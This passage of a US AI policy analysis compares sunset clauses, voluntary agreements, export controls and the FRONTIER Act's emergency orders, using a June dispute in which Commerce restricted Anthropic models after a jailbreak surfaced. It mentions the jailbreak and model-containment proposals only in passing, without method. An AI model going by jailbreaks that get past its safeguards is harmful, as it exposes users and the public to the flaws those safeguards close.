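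### Expiry dates and early mistakes

The Great American AI Act would have ended its preemption of state laws after three years. The FRONTIER Act narrows preemption to three subjects but drops the expiry date.

Whether an expiry date helps depends on who wants the provision renewed. If preemption expires, states regain their powers, so developers who want a single national rule have a reason to bargain. If the safety duties expire, developers are free of them and so have a reason to stall. When the export statute lapsed in 1994, Congress was under little pressure to renew it because the president could keep the controls going without it. A sunset clause on preemption therefore seems more likely to produce a new agreement than one on the duties.

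Lawmakers have good reason to expect that they will need a new agreement. They would be defining a technology that changes several times a year, and they could not correct the definitions by publishing a notice, as NIH did with its genetic engineering Guidelines. The FRONTIER Act already contains a small mistake in its rulemaking section, which refers to lettered subsections of the definitions although they are numbered. A judge would probably work out what Congress meant, but after enactment only Congress could make a correction that a clerk can make today.

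The sponsors rely mostly on required reviews instead. The under secretary would reconsider the thresholds at least every two years, and Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the verification organisations were independent and numerous enough. Such reviews let the law stay in force while officials look for errors, but nobody has to act on the findings. The under secretary could not lower the thresholds even if a review showed that they should be lower.

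### Voluntary agreements

President Trump's June order left the decision to developers. Such agreements are quick to make and change, so a mistaken one does no lasting harm. They also spare developers a long wait before release. R Street adds that every AI model, like all software, will have flaws that need fixing, and that treating each flaw as a national emergency will slow American companies without making anyone safer.

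Rep. Josh Gottheimer replied on the day of the signing that a purely voluntary arrangement "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). The ARI coalition makes the same complaint about the companies' own commitments, which go only as far as the companies allow.

Voluntary agreements do not bind the government either, and this weakness should trouble supporters of light regulation more. Anthropic had let American officials test its models before the June release, but the Commerce Department still restricted them three days afterwards. R Street itself concluded that the country needs frameworks "durable and predictable enough" for others to build on, and an agreement that either side can ignore is not durable or predictable.

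### The June dispute under three designs

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how much the choice of design would matter in practice. The table is based on the assumption that the 2018 statute's limits on court review would still apply, since the Remote Access Security Act builds on that statute.

| | Voluntary framework | Export controls with the Remote Access Security Act | FRONTIER Act emergency order |
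|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Developer, once the NSA says whether the model is covered | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary |
| Evidence | Classified cyber benchmark | No public findings required | Preliminary basis at first, then written findings |
| Time | Up to 30 days of access before wider early release | Immediate, with no end date | Immediate, for at most 45 days without a final order |
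| Appeal | None, because nothing is binding | Mostly constitutional claims or claims that officials exceeded the statute | Hearing ruling within 30 days of a request, then the Washington courts |

Under the voluntary framework, the NSA would have tested the models before release, but that might not have changed much. Government testers had already examined Fable 5 before its launch, and the jailbreak came to light only afterwards. A compulsory version of the review, like the one Gottheimer and Lawler propose, could have missed it too. Once officials learned of the jailbreak, they could only have asked Anthropic to act.

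If the Remote Access Security Act had been in force, Secretary Lutnick could have sent the same letter on firmer legal ground, because Anthropic would have lost much of its argument that answering a prompt from abroad is not an export. The Act would not have given Anthropic a right to see the evidence or set an end date for the restriction. Gottheimer's proposed Cloud Security Act would likewise extend Commerce's controls, in this case to foreigners who rent restricted chips through cloud companies (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) describes the bill as closing a "dangerous workaround").

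Suppose Lutnick had served a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act on Friday 12 June. Congress would have had a copy by Monday. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing that day, Lutnick would have had to rule by 15 July, and without a final order the restriction would have lapsed a week later. Anthropic could also have applied at once to have the order lifted, and he would have had to answer within 14 days, by 29 June, one day before the real controls ended. No judge could have stepped in during those weeks unless Anthropic raised a constitutional claim.

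The biggest difference is what Lutnick would have had to show. A jailbreak that exposed a few known flaws falls far short of $1 billion in damage, though officials could point to what a broader jailbreak would have unlocked. Anthropic's best evidence was that other public models gave the same results, and it is unclear how much that would count under the bill. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. But a separate exclusion for public information does not cover information available only from another AI model. A court would have to reconcile the two before anyone knew whether the government had to meet an incremental-risk test.

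Lutnick might also have avoided the bill's exclusive procedure, which covers only restrictions that rest substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. His letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the technology. Anthropic could have sued immediately in Washington, under a provision the bill creates for such claims, and argued that imminent catastrophic risk was the real reason. The company would then have had to prove what officials were thinking.

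### A Democratic Congress and a president who can veto

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. WilmerHale counted 256 Democrats to 169 Republicans in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, with a few seats not yet assigned. On those figures, Democrats would need five Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators if every member voted.

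President Trump has given little sign that he would sign a broad safety law. He wrote on 14 September that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX". But he does want Congress to preempt state laws, and Democrats now control whether it will. A bill that traded some preemption for some federal duties would resemble the 2016 compromise on food labels. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues from the libertarian side that the threat of a veto creates an opening for light rules aimed at the main concerns. Safety groups may prefer no bill to such a bill, since state laws would stay in force without one.

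Democrats could also attach a narrower measure to a bill that Trump needs, as Congress did with the 2018 export statute and the TikTok law. An emergency power with deadlines might suit this route, because some Republicans disliked the June controls and the measure would limit the president as well as the companies.

Members of Congress were already preparing plans before the election. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted the bill to include rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Lieu had privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On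 AI Harms* reports. Having several rival plans is encouraging but also worrying, because disagreement between sponsors helped defeat the genetic engineering bills of 1977.

Congress can do some oversight without the president's signature. The new majorities can hold hearings and issue subpoenas from January, and WilmerHale expects them to ask how the testing centre's work and independence have changed. They can press Commerce for the evidence behind the June letter. Four House members requested that evidence but had no power to compel an answer. The majorities can also refuse to fund agencies that will not reply, though spending bills are also subject to the president's veto.

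If a statute passes before January 2029, Trump's appointees will write its first rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would choose the under secretary, who would set the minimum requirements and license the verification organisations. The secretary would also decide whether to issue an emergency order for any model. State attorneys general could sue developers that violated their duties, but they could not make the secretary issue an order or write a strict rule.
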